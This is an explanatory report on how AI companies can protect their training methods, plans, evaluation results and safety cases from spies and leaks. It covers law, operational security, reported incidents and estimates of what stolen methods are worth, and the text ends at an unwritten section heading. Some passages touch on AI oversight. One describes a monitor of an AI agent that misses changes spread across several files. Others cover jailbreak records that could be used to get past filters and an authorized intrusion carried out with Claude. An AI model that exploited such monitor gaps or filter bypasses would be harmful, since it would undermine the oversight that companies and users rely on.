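# Protecting AI companies' plans and safety research from espionage

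## What does an AI company need to keep secret besides its model weights?

The best-known secret of a company that develops advanced AI is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the files containing these numbers can run the model. Non-weight information is everything else the company keeps confidential, whether in code, documents, messages or people's heads. It includes the methods researchers used to build the model, plans for the next one, test results, and drafts in which staff argue that a system is safe to use.

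### Why security work began with the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organization RAND, covers only the weights, partly because of what a thief gains by stealing them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the weights are the product of that computing and of the data and research behind it. A rival would need all of these to reproduce the weights, but a thief needs only the model's architecture (the layout of calculations that use the weights) and enough computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of running it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

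Weights are also comparatively easy to guard. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, so a company has a fair chance of noticing if someone tries to copy them out. Most employees who use the model never need to read the files, because they send it inputs through an interface, which engineers can build to resist copying. The architecture is much less information, so an engineer can memorize it, and many more people need to know it to do their jobs. RAND therefore left architecture, training data and source code out of its study, though it called protecting them crucial.

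### Four kinds of non-weight information

Besides its model weights, an AI company needs to protect its algorithmic insights, which are techniques or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts these insights by whether developers use them before or during training, after training, or while the finished model is running. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and further training pushes the first model toward answers that score well. The method is now public. Someone who stole it before publication would not have had a model to run, but would have known how to improve every language model they trained afterward.

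Insights range in length from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how hard it is to steal. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is compact enough that a stranger could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

A strategic plan sets out what a company intends to do about research, products, computing power, deals and relations with government. A roadmap is a strategic plan with dates. A typical one might be a set of board slides showing that the company will start training its next model in March, on rented computers in a named country, and release it in September. A competitor could use the slides to time its own release, even though they wouldn't help an engineer build anything.

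Evaluation results are what tests show about a model's abilities, behavior and safeguards. Before release, a company may pay specialists to try to make the model help with a crime. If they succeed, the company needs a record of the wording that worked, how often it worked and which filter missed it, so that it can repair the filter. Until the filter is repaired, anyone who steals that record can use it as instructions for getting past the filter.

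A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose staff draft a safety case arguing that an AI agent can safely work on the company's own code because a second system checks each of its actions. A colleague comments in the margin that the checker misses changes spread across several files, and nobody has replied yet. The final version may fix the problem or make a better argument, but someone who stole the draft would learn about the unresolved doubt and who raised it.

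### Where the information sits

A hypothetical case from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrates how quickly a secret training recipe can spread inside a company. The recipe lets the company train models as capable as its competitors' with much less computing. A researcher on another team needs to know how the recipe depends on the training data, so she asks a colleague over Slack, a workplace chat service. The colleague pastes the whole recipe, with its settings and the analysis behind it, into a channel that dozens of employees can read, and the researcher downloads it to her laptop. Neither meant any harm, but nobody knows how many copies now exist.

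The researcher needed only one fact about the recipe but received all of it, as happens in offices where sharing is normal. Other non-weight information spreads in similar ways. Plans appear in board papers, budget spreadsheets and supplier contracts, and are known to everyone who attended the meeting. Employees copy test results from logs into charts, chat threads and bug reports. A safety case sits in a shared document with comments and old versions, and copies go to any external reviewer, a person or body outside the company that checks its safety claims. Information can now also spread through internal AI assistants, since an assistant with access to the whole codebase can repeat a restricted method to an employee without permission to open the original file.

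A company can delete stray copies of its model weights and limit who can access them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that ordinary steps like these cut the risk substantially. It cannot protect a training recipe in the same way. Employees can use a model without seeing its weights, but researchers have to read and understand a training method to improve it, and reviewers have to do the same with a safety argument to judge it, so they remember what they read after they leave work. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

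### Who wants it

Commercial rivals want methods that save them money and plans that let them move first. State intelligence services may want the same things for their country's companies, and may also want to know what a model could do for their military or their hackers. Criminals steal secrets to sell or to use for extortion. A gang with no use for a training recipe can sell it to a buyer who has the computers and engineers to use it.

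An insider is someone with legitimate access who takes or passes on information without permission. Insiders may work for any of these adversaries because of a bribe, a threat or their own beliefs. Or they may act for themselves, to start a company or settle a grudge. A patient adversary can also train an agent and then help them become a strong candidate for a sensitive job. RAND sorts attackers into five grades, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state's top-priority operation with up to $1 billion. It puts insiders in the middle grade, along with crime syndicates and industrial spies.

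The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were consistently most concerned about human intelligence, which means getting information through people. This is a small panel's judgment and not a count of thefts, but it is plausible because much of what a spy would want can come out in conversation, and AI researchers work in a culture that rewards discussing their work. A spy who asks good questions at a conference dinner may get an answer from someone who doesn't know it is secret. Former employees pose a similar problem because they may not know which parts of their expertise belong to their old employer.

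### What US law protects

American law covers much of this as trade secrets. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) includes all types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, and lists "plans" and "methods" among its examples. The information can be on paper, on a disk or in no tangible form. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* adds that facts an employee has memorized at work can also qualify.

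Information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. A training recipe or a roadmap easily meets the condition about value. An unflattering test result is a harder case because embarrassment is not economic value, and the company would have to show what a competitor could gain from knowing the result. The condition about reasonable measures gives companies a legal reason to limit internal access, since a defendant could argue that a company that let its recipe circulate in open chat channels had not tried to keep it secret.

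Anyone who steals such a secret may commit one of two federal crimes. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provision, the thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an organization or agent that acts for one. An individual faces up to 15 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million. Ordinary theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison and requires that the thief intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2016) notes that economic espionage does not require the thief to know that the owner will be harmed.

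The ordinary offense also requires a link to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. Until 2012, the secret had to relate to or be included in a product made for or placed in commerce. Congress then changed the wording to a product or service "used in or intended for use in" commerce. The addition of services suits an AI company that sells access to its model over the internet without providing copies.

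So an engineer who takes a recipe to a private startup abroad faces the lesser charge, unless prosecutors can tie the startup to a state. The law treats a company that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors as an arm of that government, so the tie is easier to prove in some countries than in others.

None of this applies to an adversary who learns a secret lawfully. The statute excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation and "any other lawful means of acquisition" from its list of improper means, so a company cannot sue a rival for working out its plans from its public job advertisements.

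### Operational security and the problem of aggregation

Operational security, or OPSEC, deals with such leaks by working out what an adversary could learn from one's activities and denying it to them. The US military developed it during the Vietnam War. By the summer of 1966, American bombing was doing less damage than commanders had expected. According to *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a formerly top-secret NSA history, enemy radio stations were sending alerts before about a third of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead.

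An investigating team, code-named Purple Dragon, went through the missions step by step as the enemy would have seen them. One likely source of the warnings was the routine flight plans that bombers had to file to cross from one air traffic control zone to another. The control center then broadcast the route, altitude and times to neighboring centers. Radio habits were another weakness. *The relevance of OPSEC*, a commentary by Sweeney, an Air Force officer, describes call signs so easy to intercept and behavior so regular that the enemy could predict missions from them.

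By April 1967, after commanders had changed their procedures, the share of strikes preceded by an alert had fallen to 5 percent, and the average warning was less than half an hour. These figures cover only the two stations that NSA had identified, so they may overstate the improvement. In later surveys of other operations, the enemy usually lost one source of warning but eventually found another.

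The flight notices were not secret, and no single one gave away the war plan. *The National OPSEC Program* (1990), an official US guide from the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff, uses the term "indicators" for harmless-looking facts that an adversary can piece together into something sensitive. Lawyers know the idea behind this wider problem of aggregation as the mosaic theory. David Pozen's 2005 law journal note, excerpted in Free Government Information's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*, described how items of little or no use individually become significant in combination. Secrecy rules handle this badly because they sort documents one at a time, and each document looks harmless by itself.

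Details that reveal little separately can expose an AI company's plans when combined. For example, a company might be planning an unannounced data center in northern Norway to train its next model. Its recruiters advertise for a high-voltage engineer who reads Norwegian. Its head of infrastructure flies to Tromsø three times in two months and posts a photograph of the harbor. A calendar visible to all staff and several contractors shows a weekly meeting called "Site N power" from March until the day before a board meeting in June. The advertisement could mean a consulting job, the trips could be holidays, and the calendar entry names no country. But someone who has all three knows roughly where the company wants to build, what for, and when it will decide.

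The official guide breaks OPSEC into five steps, which the company could apply like this:

1. Identify critical information. Staff settle what would do real harm in an adversary's hands. Here it is the site and the date of the decision, and not the company's appetite for computing power, which everyone assumes.
2. Analyze threats. They ask who wants that information and what each adversary is able to collect. A rival bidding for the same electricity can read job boards. An intelligence service might also obtain airline records.
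3. Find vulnerabilities. They follow the project from start to finish as an outsider would see it. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff warned that the most accessible indicators usually come from support work such as administration, budgeting and logistics. In this case they come from recruiting, travel and scheduling, whose staff may not know that there is a secret to keep.
4. Assess risk. ODNI's *Understanding OPSEC* (2023), a bulletin from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, gives the formula as threat times vulnerability times impact. The factors have no units, so the sum is only a rule of thumb, but it does show that a glaring weakness matters little if no one is looking or if the secret is worth nothing.
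5. Apply countermeasures. The company can rename the meeting and hide its details, place the advertisement through an agency, and ask travelers to post their photographs later.

Current practice adds a sixth step, a periodic check on whether the measures work. *The OPSEC cycle explained* (2023), from the Pentagon's contract management agency (DCMA), includes this step in a continuous cycle. Each countermeasure also has drawbacks. A job advertisement that does not mention Norway will attract fewer engineers who want to live there, and colleagues who cannot see what a meeting is about cannot point out that another team has already solved the problem. Where protection is too burdensome, the Interagency OPSEC Support Staff left the manager to choose between accepting the damage and cancelling the operation.

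## What have spies and leaks taken from AI companies so far?

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that it had been there since about September 28. On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

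According to the criminal complaint, which the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarizes, people in the room often discussed proprietary research, product plans and business-development opportunities. They also often discussed nonpublic information about OpenAI's technical progress, strategic decisions, capabilities, priorities, dealings with government and commercial relationships. The research would help a rival's engineers. Most of the rest is strategic plans, which executives often talk through before anyone writes them down.

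The conference room had no camera when the recorder was planted, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan nearby about six times in September, although he had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then put a camera inside. According to the FBI, it filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television in the week of his arrest. The complaint also alleges, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), that Alfozan repeatedly used a workplace productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, and that he left a bag unattended in another room with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder inside. If the allegation about the tool is right, ordinary scheduling data helped him choose a target. A visible calendar could give away the site of a planned data center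 in a similar way.

When the complaint became public on October 13, OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover what executives said in meetings, so everything on the complaint's list could still have been taken. It also reflected only what OpenAI knew that day. In late November, prosecutors said he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*).

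Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) describes another court filing, from November 25. According to the filing, investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, at least one of which involved representatives of a foreign government. Prosecutors think many of the recordings may contain trade secrets. They also say that Alfozan had AI-generated transcripts, which he had sorted by date and content. The article's details call for some caution, because Focal News is a small local outlet and gives October 5 as the date the recorder was planted, which is five days after OpenAI found it.

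Nobody has proved whom the recordings were for. By mid-October prosecutors had not said what Alfozan planned to do with them, though they described "frequent communication" with a member of the Saudi royal family who kept trying to recruit him to an AI venture in the kingdom. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. Such messages could come from someone recruiting a spy or from someone who simply wanted to hire an engineer. Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) also reports the prosecutors' claim that a Saudi military official booked and paid for the one-way ticket on which his wife and young son left the country the day after his arrest. His lawyers answer that he had bought the family's original tickets, for a paternity leave in Saudi Arabia, more than two weeks before he allegedly bugged the room, and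 that he was weeks away from a citizenship interview.

Judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail on October 19, then allowed his release on a $1 million bond on November 24. Tse told the hearing that the case before him was not, for now, a "spy story", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defense had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that this wrongly assumed their investigation was over, as Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports. The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and it scheduled a hearing for December 3. Proceedings in the main case are due to begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释*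 (2026).

Officials have described the case in stronger terms than the charge supports. In the Department of Justice's announcement, FBI Director Kash Patel called the protection of such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and the local US attorney called it a matter of national security. But prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with economic espionage or theft of trade secrets. Either charge would require them to prove whom he meant to benefit, which they don't have to do for the eavesdropping charge.

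### The break-in at OpenAI's internal forum

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models. Cade Metz of The New York Times revealed this in July 2024 in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, relying on two people who knew about the break-in.

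By then OpenAI's staff had known for more than a year. Executives told them at a company meeting in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That belief may well be right, but it is the company's own conclusion, and OpenAI chose not to ask federal investigators to identify the hacker.

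The forum, like the chat channel in RAND's hypothetical case, contained researchers' explanations to one another. A thief who reads such explanations learns the reasoning behind a method and the problems people ran into, which finished code often doesn't show. The public has never learned which designs the hacker took or whether anyone built on them.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft was at Google, where Linwei Ding, a software engineer, copied thousands of pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade secret theft.

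The files he took were mostly about how to build and run the computers that train AI models, and did not include a trained model. They described Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and its systems built on graphics processors. They also covered the software that lets the chips exchange data, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a network card that Google designed for the purpose.

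Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded these to a personal account. According to the indictment, this helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because a system that monitors transfers of original files may not detect retyped or pasted text. A colleague also scanned Ding's badge at a Google building, which made it look as if he was at work when he was in China.

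While still working for Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company, then founded another and became its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, writing that he wanted to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. This application, and evidence that he meant to assist two state-controlled bodies, helped prosecutors tie the theft to a foreign government.

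At trial, Ding's lawyer argued that documents open to thousands of Google employees could not be trade secrets, but the jury disagreed. The verdict doesn't establish how much damage was done, because prosecutors had to prove what Ding intended, not that anyone benefited. Ding used the material to promote himself to investors, and there is no public sign that he or anyone else built the promised supercomputer with it.

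Most disputes over departing AI employees never reach a criminal court. According to Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, companies typically allege that an employee took model-related secrets in the last days of a job, hid the copying and went straight to a competitor. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made such a claim against a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI, with permission to amend it, because it did not adequately allege misconduct by OpenAI itself. A company may be able to show from its logs that someone copied a file, but showing that a new employer used the contents is much harder because any evidence would be in the new employer's own research.

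### The approach to Nvidia's chief executive

Spies can also get close to people who know secrets. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive, had had an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Nvidia designs the chips that most leading AI companies use to train and run their models.

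The report describes a suspicion about her and does not establish that she worked for Chinese intelligence or that Huang told her anything confidential. The case is relevant because the head of a company that supplies most of an industry would know about the company's future chips, and could also know how much computing power its customers had ordered and for when. An outsider could use those orders to estimate when each customer plans to train its next large model, so one well-placed person at a supplier may hold pieces of several AI companies' strategic plans.

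Officials elsewhere describe similar approaches to people with less power. German prosecutors allege that a married couple posed as interpreters and car-industry employees to cultivate professors of AI, computer science and aerospace. Martin and Heijmans write that the couple drew some of them to China to give paid "civilian" lectures that were actually for state arms companies. If the allegations are true, the professors may have thought they were only teaching. Taiwan's government says Chinese operatives look on social media for soldiers in debt, offer them loans, and later press them for secrets and introductions to colleagues.

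Companies have few technical defenses against this, and government help is uneven. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* that American military investigators say they help companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that the help is often one-sided.

### A security test that reached OpenAI's private code

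In the summer of 2026, a small security firm, Hacktron AI, broke into OpenAI without help from an employee. Its researchers used Claude, the AI model of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. They began on July 23 with a flaw connected to Discourse, third-party software for running online forums. They then got into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account, and eventually into the company's internal area on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, September 2026), which draws on The Wall Street Journal, describes the break-in.

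Nobody stole anything here in the usual sense. Hacktron reported the flaws, and OpenAI repaired them, cancelled the affected login sessions and paid the firm a $6,500 reward. But a criminal who found the same route first could have used it in secret. The test is strong evidence that this was possible, in a way stronger than a prosecutor's allegation, because OpenAI confirmed the flaws by fixing them.

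The researchers started from software that OpenAI had not written, so careful coding at OpenAI would not have prevented the first step. They then went through one employee's account with an AI assistant. Such an account can hold pasted code, half-written documents and questions that reveal what its owner is working on. If the employee has connected it to other services, it can also give access to whatever is stored there.

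### Accidents and a breached supplier

Anthropic accidentally revealed two of its own secrets within a week. In late March 2026, Fortune reported that the company had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. Its publishing system made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting. One file was a draft blog post that described an unannounced model, Claude Mythos, as a step change in ability and warned of serious cybersecurity risks. Another file described a private retreat for European chief executives. Anthropic blamed human error and blocked public access to the files after Fortune contacted it.

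The draft combined a product plan with a summary of evaluation results. Information has a shelf life, which is how long it stays valuable before someone supersedes it, fixes the problem or finds it out independently. The draft's shelf life was very short, because Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos on April 7, less than two weeks after the leak was reported. Investors still reacted, and shares in several cybersecurity companies fell the day after the report. A competitor planning its own April launch could also have used the advance notice.

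In a different mistake on March 31, Anthropic included a debugging file in an update to Claude Code, a tool programmers use to have Claude write and run software. The file led back to about half a million lines of readable source code. Within hours people had copied the code across GitHub, and programmers soon published their own versions in other languages. Anthropic said the leak was a packaging error, not a security breach, and had exposed no customer data or passwords. It sent copyright notices to have the copies removed, and mistakenly included some unrelated projects.

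The leaked code showed how Anthropic had built the software that controls what its model sees, which tools it can use and when it must ask for permission, but it contained no model weights. It also contained switches for unreleased features, so competitors could read part of the company's product plans. This is the clearest case here of outsiders using the material they obtained, and no spy was involved. Takedown notices can remove copies of the code, but people who have read it can still use its ideas, and trade secret law offers little protection to an owner who has published the secret.

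The breach at Mercor, also in March, exposed several AI companies at once. Mercor recruits specialists to write and grade training material for customers that include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool that programs use to connect to AI models, and Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected. A hacking group using the name Lapsus$ then claimed to have several terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and records about its contractors. Mercor confirmed the breach, but the claims about how much was stolen and what it contained come largely from criminals who wanted to sell the data.

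Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI began to examine whether the breach had exposed its training projects. A company's instructions to its graders spell out what it counts as a good answer, and its list of hired specialists shows which skills it wants its next model to have. A competitor that saw a set of tasks for tax lawyers, for example, would learn about a coming product and how to train it. An AI company can lose this information through a contractor even if it guards its own network well.

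### What the record leaves out

The table lists the main cases by start date. "Known use" means that someone who took or received the material is known to have used it, not just possessed it.

| Case | What the person or group reached | Route | Standing of the evidence | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Designs for AI chips and supercomputers | Employee copied files to a personal account | Jury convicted Linwei Ding | Pitches to investors; no known product |
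| OpenAI forum, 2023 | Staff discussions of AI designs | Hacker entered messaging systems | Press report from two people with knowledge | None known |
| Anthropic's Mythos draft, March 2026 | Unreleased model and its cyber risks | Files left open to search | Company confirmed the error | Investors traded on the news |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Company data, possibly customers' training projects | Malicious code in a shared tool | Mercor confirmed a breach; contents partly the hackers' claim | None known |
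| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code and unreleased features | Debugging file in a public update | Company confirmed the error | Copies and rewrites |
| OpenAI code, July 2026 | Private code repositories | Flaw in outside software, then an employee's account | Testers reported it; OpenAI fixed the flaws | None; authorized research |
| OpenAI conference room, September 2026 | Executives' conversations | Hidden recorder, allegedly an employee's | Criminal charge; not-guilty plea | None known |
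| Nvidia, reported November 2026 | Close contact with the chief executive | Personal relationship | Suspicion in press reports | None known |

A case enters the record only if someone notices it and then talks, so these eight cases are a poor basis for estimating how often spies succeed or which route they prefer. OpenAI's staff happened to find a recorder behind a television. Ding risked exposure by presenting himself to investors as the head of a company. The forum break-in stayed private for over a year, and might never have become public if two people hadn't been willing to speak to a reporter. Accidental leaks are the easiest to count because the public finds them first.

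The record probably undercounts thefts by the most skilled attackers. When a state intelligence service copies a company's forum, nothing goes missing that would alert the company, and the stolen method may surface years later in a rival's model, where it looks like independent research. Companies that discover a theft can have good commercial reasons to keep it from customers and investors. The record also overrepresents large American companies, because reporters watch them closely and their government prosecutes such thefts. The table includes no Chinese AI companies, though someone very likely spies on them.

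Espionage can also be overstated. Officials and employers can describe an ordinary job dispute as espionage, and suspicious conduct by a foreign citizen may attract more attention than the same conduct by an American. Counts of investigations are also hard to interpret. Martin and Heijmans note that MI5, Britain's security service, had a China-related caseload seven times as large in 2022 as in 2018. That increase could reflect more spying or more officers looking for it.

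The cases still help in deciding what to protect, because one success shows that a route works. Copied notes, a forum, a contractor and a recorder in a meeting room can all expose information other than model weights, and securing the weights closes none of these routes. The "known use" column has too few entries to show how much a rival gains from the information.

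## How much does stolen research knowledge help a rival?

### A finished model or the means to build one

A thief who has a leading model's weights can train the model further or sell access to it without doing any research, but newer models will soon overtake it. A stolen training method gives the thief nothing to run, but they can use it in every model they train afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and argue that it makes some insights more valuable strategically than any one model.

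The size of the advantage depends on the thief. Only someone with enough chips, data and skilled engineers could follow a stolen recipe for training a leading model, but a thief without these could still sell it or use part of it to fix a weakness in an existing system. Techniques applied after training are easier to exploit, because many cost little to use and work on models that anyone can download. A small team could benefit from them without training its own model from scratch.

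Brass-Gershovich and colleagues assumed in their hypothetical case that the training recipe would save hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. They did not try to estimate the value of particular thefts.

### Six properties of an insight

They offer six properties for describing an insight. Size, access, medium and observability affect how easily someone can steal it, while transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. The table applies them to two invented examples: a setting that stops very large training runs from failing, and a system that filters web pages into training text.

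| Property | Question | Stability setting | Filtering system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information is it? | Two sentences | 30,000 lines of code |
| Access | Who needs it to do their job? | Everyone who launches a large run | One data team |
| Medium | Where does it exist? | Settings files, a chat thread, memories | A code repository and its documentation |
| Observability | Can outsiders detect it? | No, it leaves no trace in the model's answers | Partly, from what the model knows well |
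| Transferability | Does it work elsewhere? | On large models of similar design | On most language models, with new work for each language |
| Shelf life | How long does it stay valuable? | Until rivals meet the same failure and solve it | Until someone builds a better filter |

An engineer could reveal a setting that keeps training stable in conversation. To take a whole data-filtering system, a thief would have to copy a repository, which the company might notice. But the idea behind the system might fit in one sentence, such as "train a small model to predict which pages improve the big one", and a capable rival could rebuild the rest. How much a thief must take therefore depends on whether the rival needs the system itself or only the idea.

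Methods vary just as widely in how much outsiders can learn about them by using the product. Anyone who used the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, could see what was new about them, but not how to train one. How long a secret stays valuable depends on rivals as well as on the method. A method can be useful for years but stay secret only briefly if three other companies are about to discover it.

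### What a lead is worth in computing power

One way to measure the value of stolen methods is by how much computing they save. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. The estimate is based on more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, all on two standard collections of text.

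A company whose methods are *m* months behind has missed *m*/8 halvings of the computing needed, so it needs 2^(*m*/8) times as much as the leader to match the leader's result. That factor is about 1.7 (2^0.75) for a six-month lead and about 2.8 (2^1.5) for a twelve-month lead.

Suppose the leader spends $100 million on a training run. A rival six months behind would spend about $168 million to get an equally good model, and a rival a year behind would spend about $283 million. If the rival steals all of the leader's methods, it saves about $68 million or $183 million on that run, and it saves again on later runs until it would have caught up anyway.

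Stolen methods let a rival that cannot buy more chips get more out of the ones it has. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for this, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains as the computing actually used multiplied by the gain in efficiency. With a year's worth of stolen methods, a $100 million training run gives the result that would have cost $283 million with the old methods.

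The eight-month figure is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, which changes the answer a good deal:

| Time for needed computing to halve | Cost of matching a $100 million run, 6 months behind | Cost, 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $230 million | $528 million |
| 8 months | $168 million | $283 million |
| 14 months | $135 million | $181 million |

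The calculation also assumes that the thief gets everything the leader has learned in those months and can use all of it. Most thefts would yield much less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much extra computing a small modern language model needed when its improvements were removed or replaced one at a time. Most individual improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold reduction compared with an older design, but the combined reduction was 7.9-fold.

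In their reconstruction, two changes account for 88 percent of the progress they could explain up to 2023 (measured on a logarithmic scale, so that gains which multiply can be added). One was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. The other was a correction to how developers divided computing between larger models and more data. If progress comes in jumps like these, a twelve-month lead may contain a major discovery or only a few small refinements, so the average rate of progress is a poor guide to how much a particular theft would help a rival.

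Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Their figures for large models are rough, because they extrapolated them from tiny models with at most 29 million learned numbers. But if the pattern holds, the formula overstates what a thief with few chips would gain, because the biggest savings appear only in big training runs.

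Stolen knowledge about data may be worth more than stolen model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took public model recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on selected pairings of the two. Better data cut the computing needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it roughly 44-fold in six years. The computing needed therefore halved about every 13 months, near the slow end of the interval that Ho and colleagues gave.

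Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research hardly matters. Its main contribution may have been to make very large training runs possible by fixing the failures that appear when developers add more chips and data, and calculations of computing saved leave this out. Patel and Han also suspect that careful data filtering helps large models less than small ones. Still, their result suggests that spies have good reason to target the people who collect and select training data, including outside suppliers such as Mercor.

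### Does the eight-month rate still hold?

Newer estimates are close to the eight-month figure, but they support it less strongly than they appear to. The online post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two alongside it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the gain at fourfold per year, which corresponds to a halving time of six months, but he offered this as a guess. Another research team estimated a threefold gain per year, which corresponds to seven and a half months, but it worked from the falling price of using models, not the cost of training them.

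More recent evidence suggests that OpenAI's progress in pretraining sped up in 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of the company's own code, even though Pachocki (2026) acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

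Methods may not be improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computing. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused computing power to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, only that METR should have considered it.

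Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. Ho and colleagues also measured text prediction, so their rate would not capture this kind of progress.

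The eight-month rate is therefore a rough guide to the past, and nobody has a reliable replacement for it. If the true halving time is now four months, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 2.8 and a twelve-month lead to a factor of 8. If gw is right, OpenAI's researchers had valuable methods for up to two years before any released model showed their effect, so a spy could have stolen a lead that outsiders couldn't see by comparing products.

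### Why failed experiments are worth stealing

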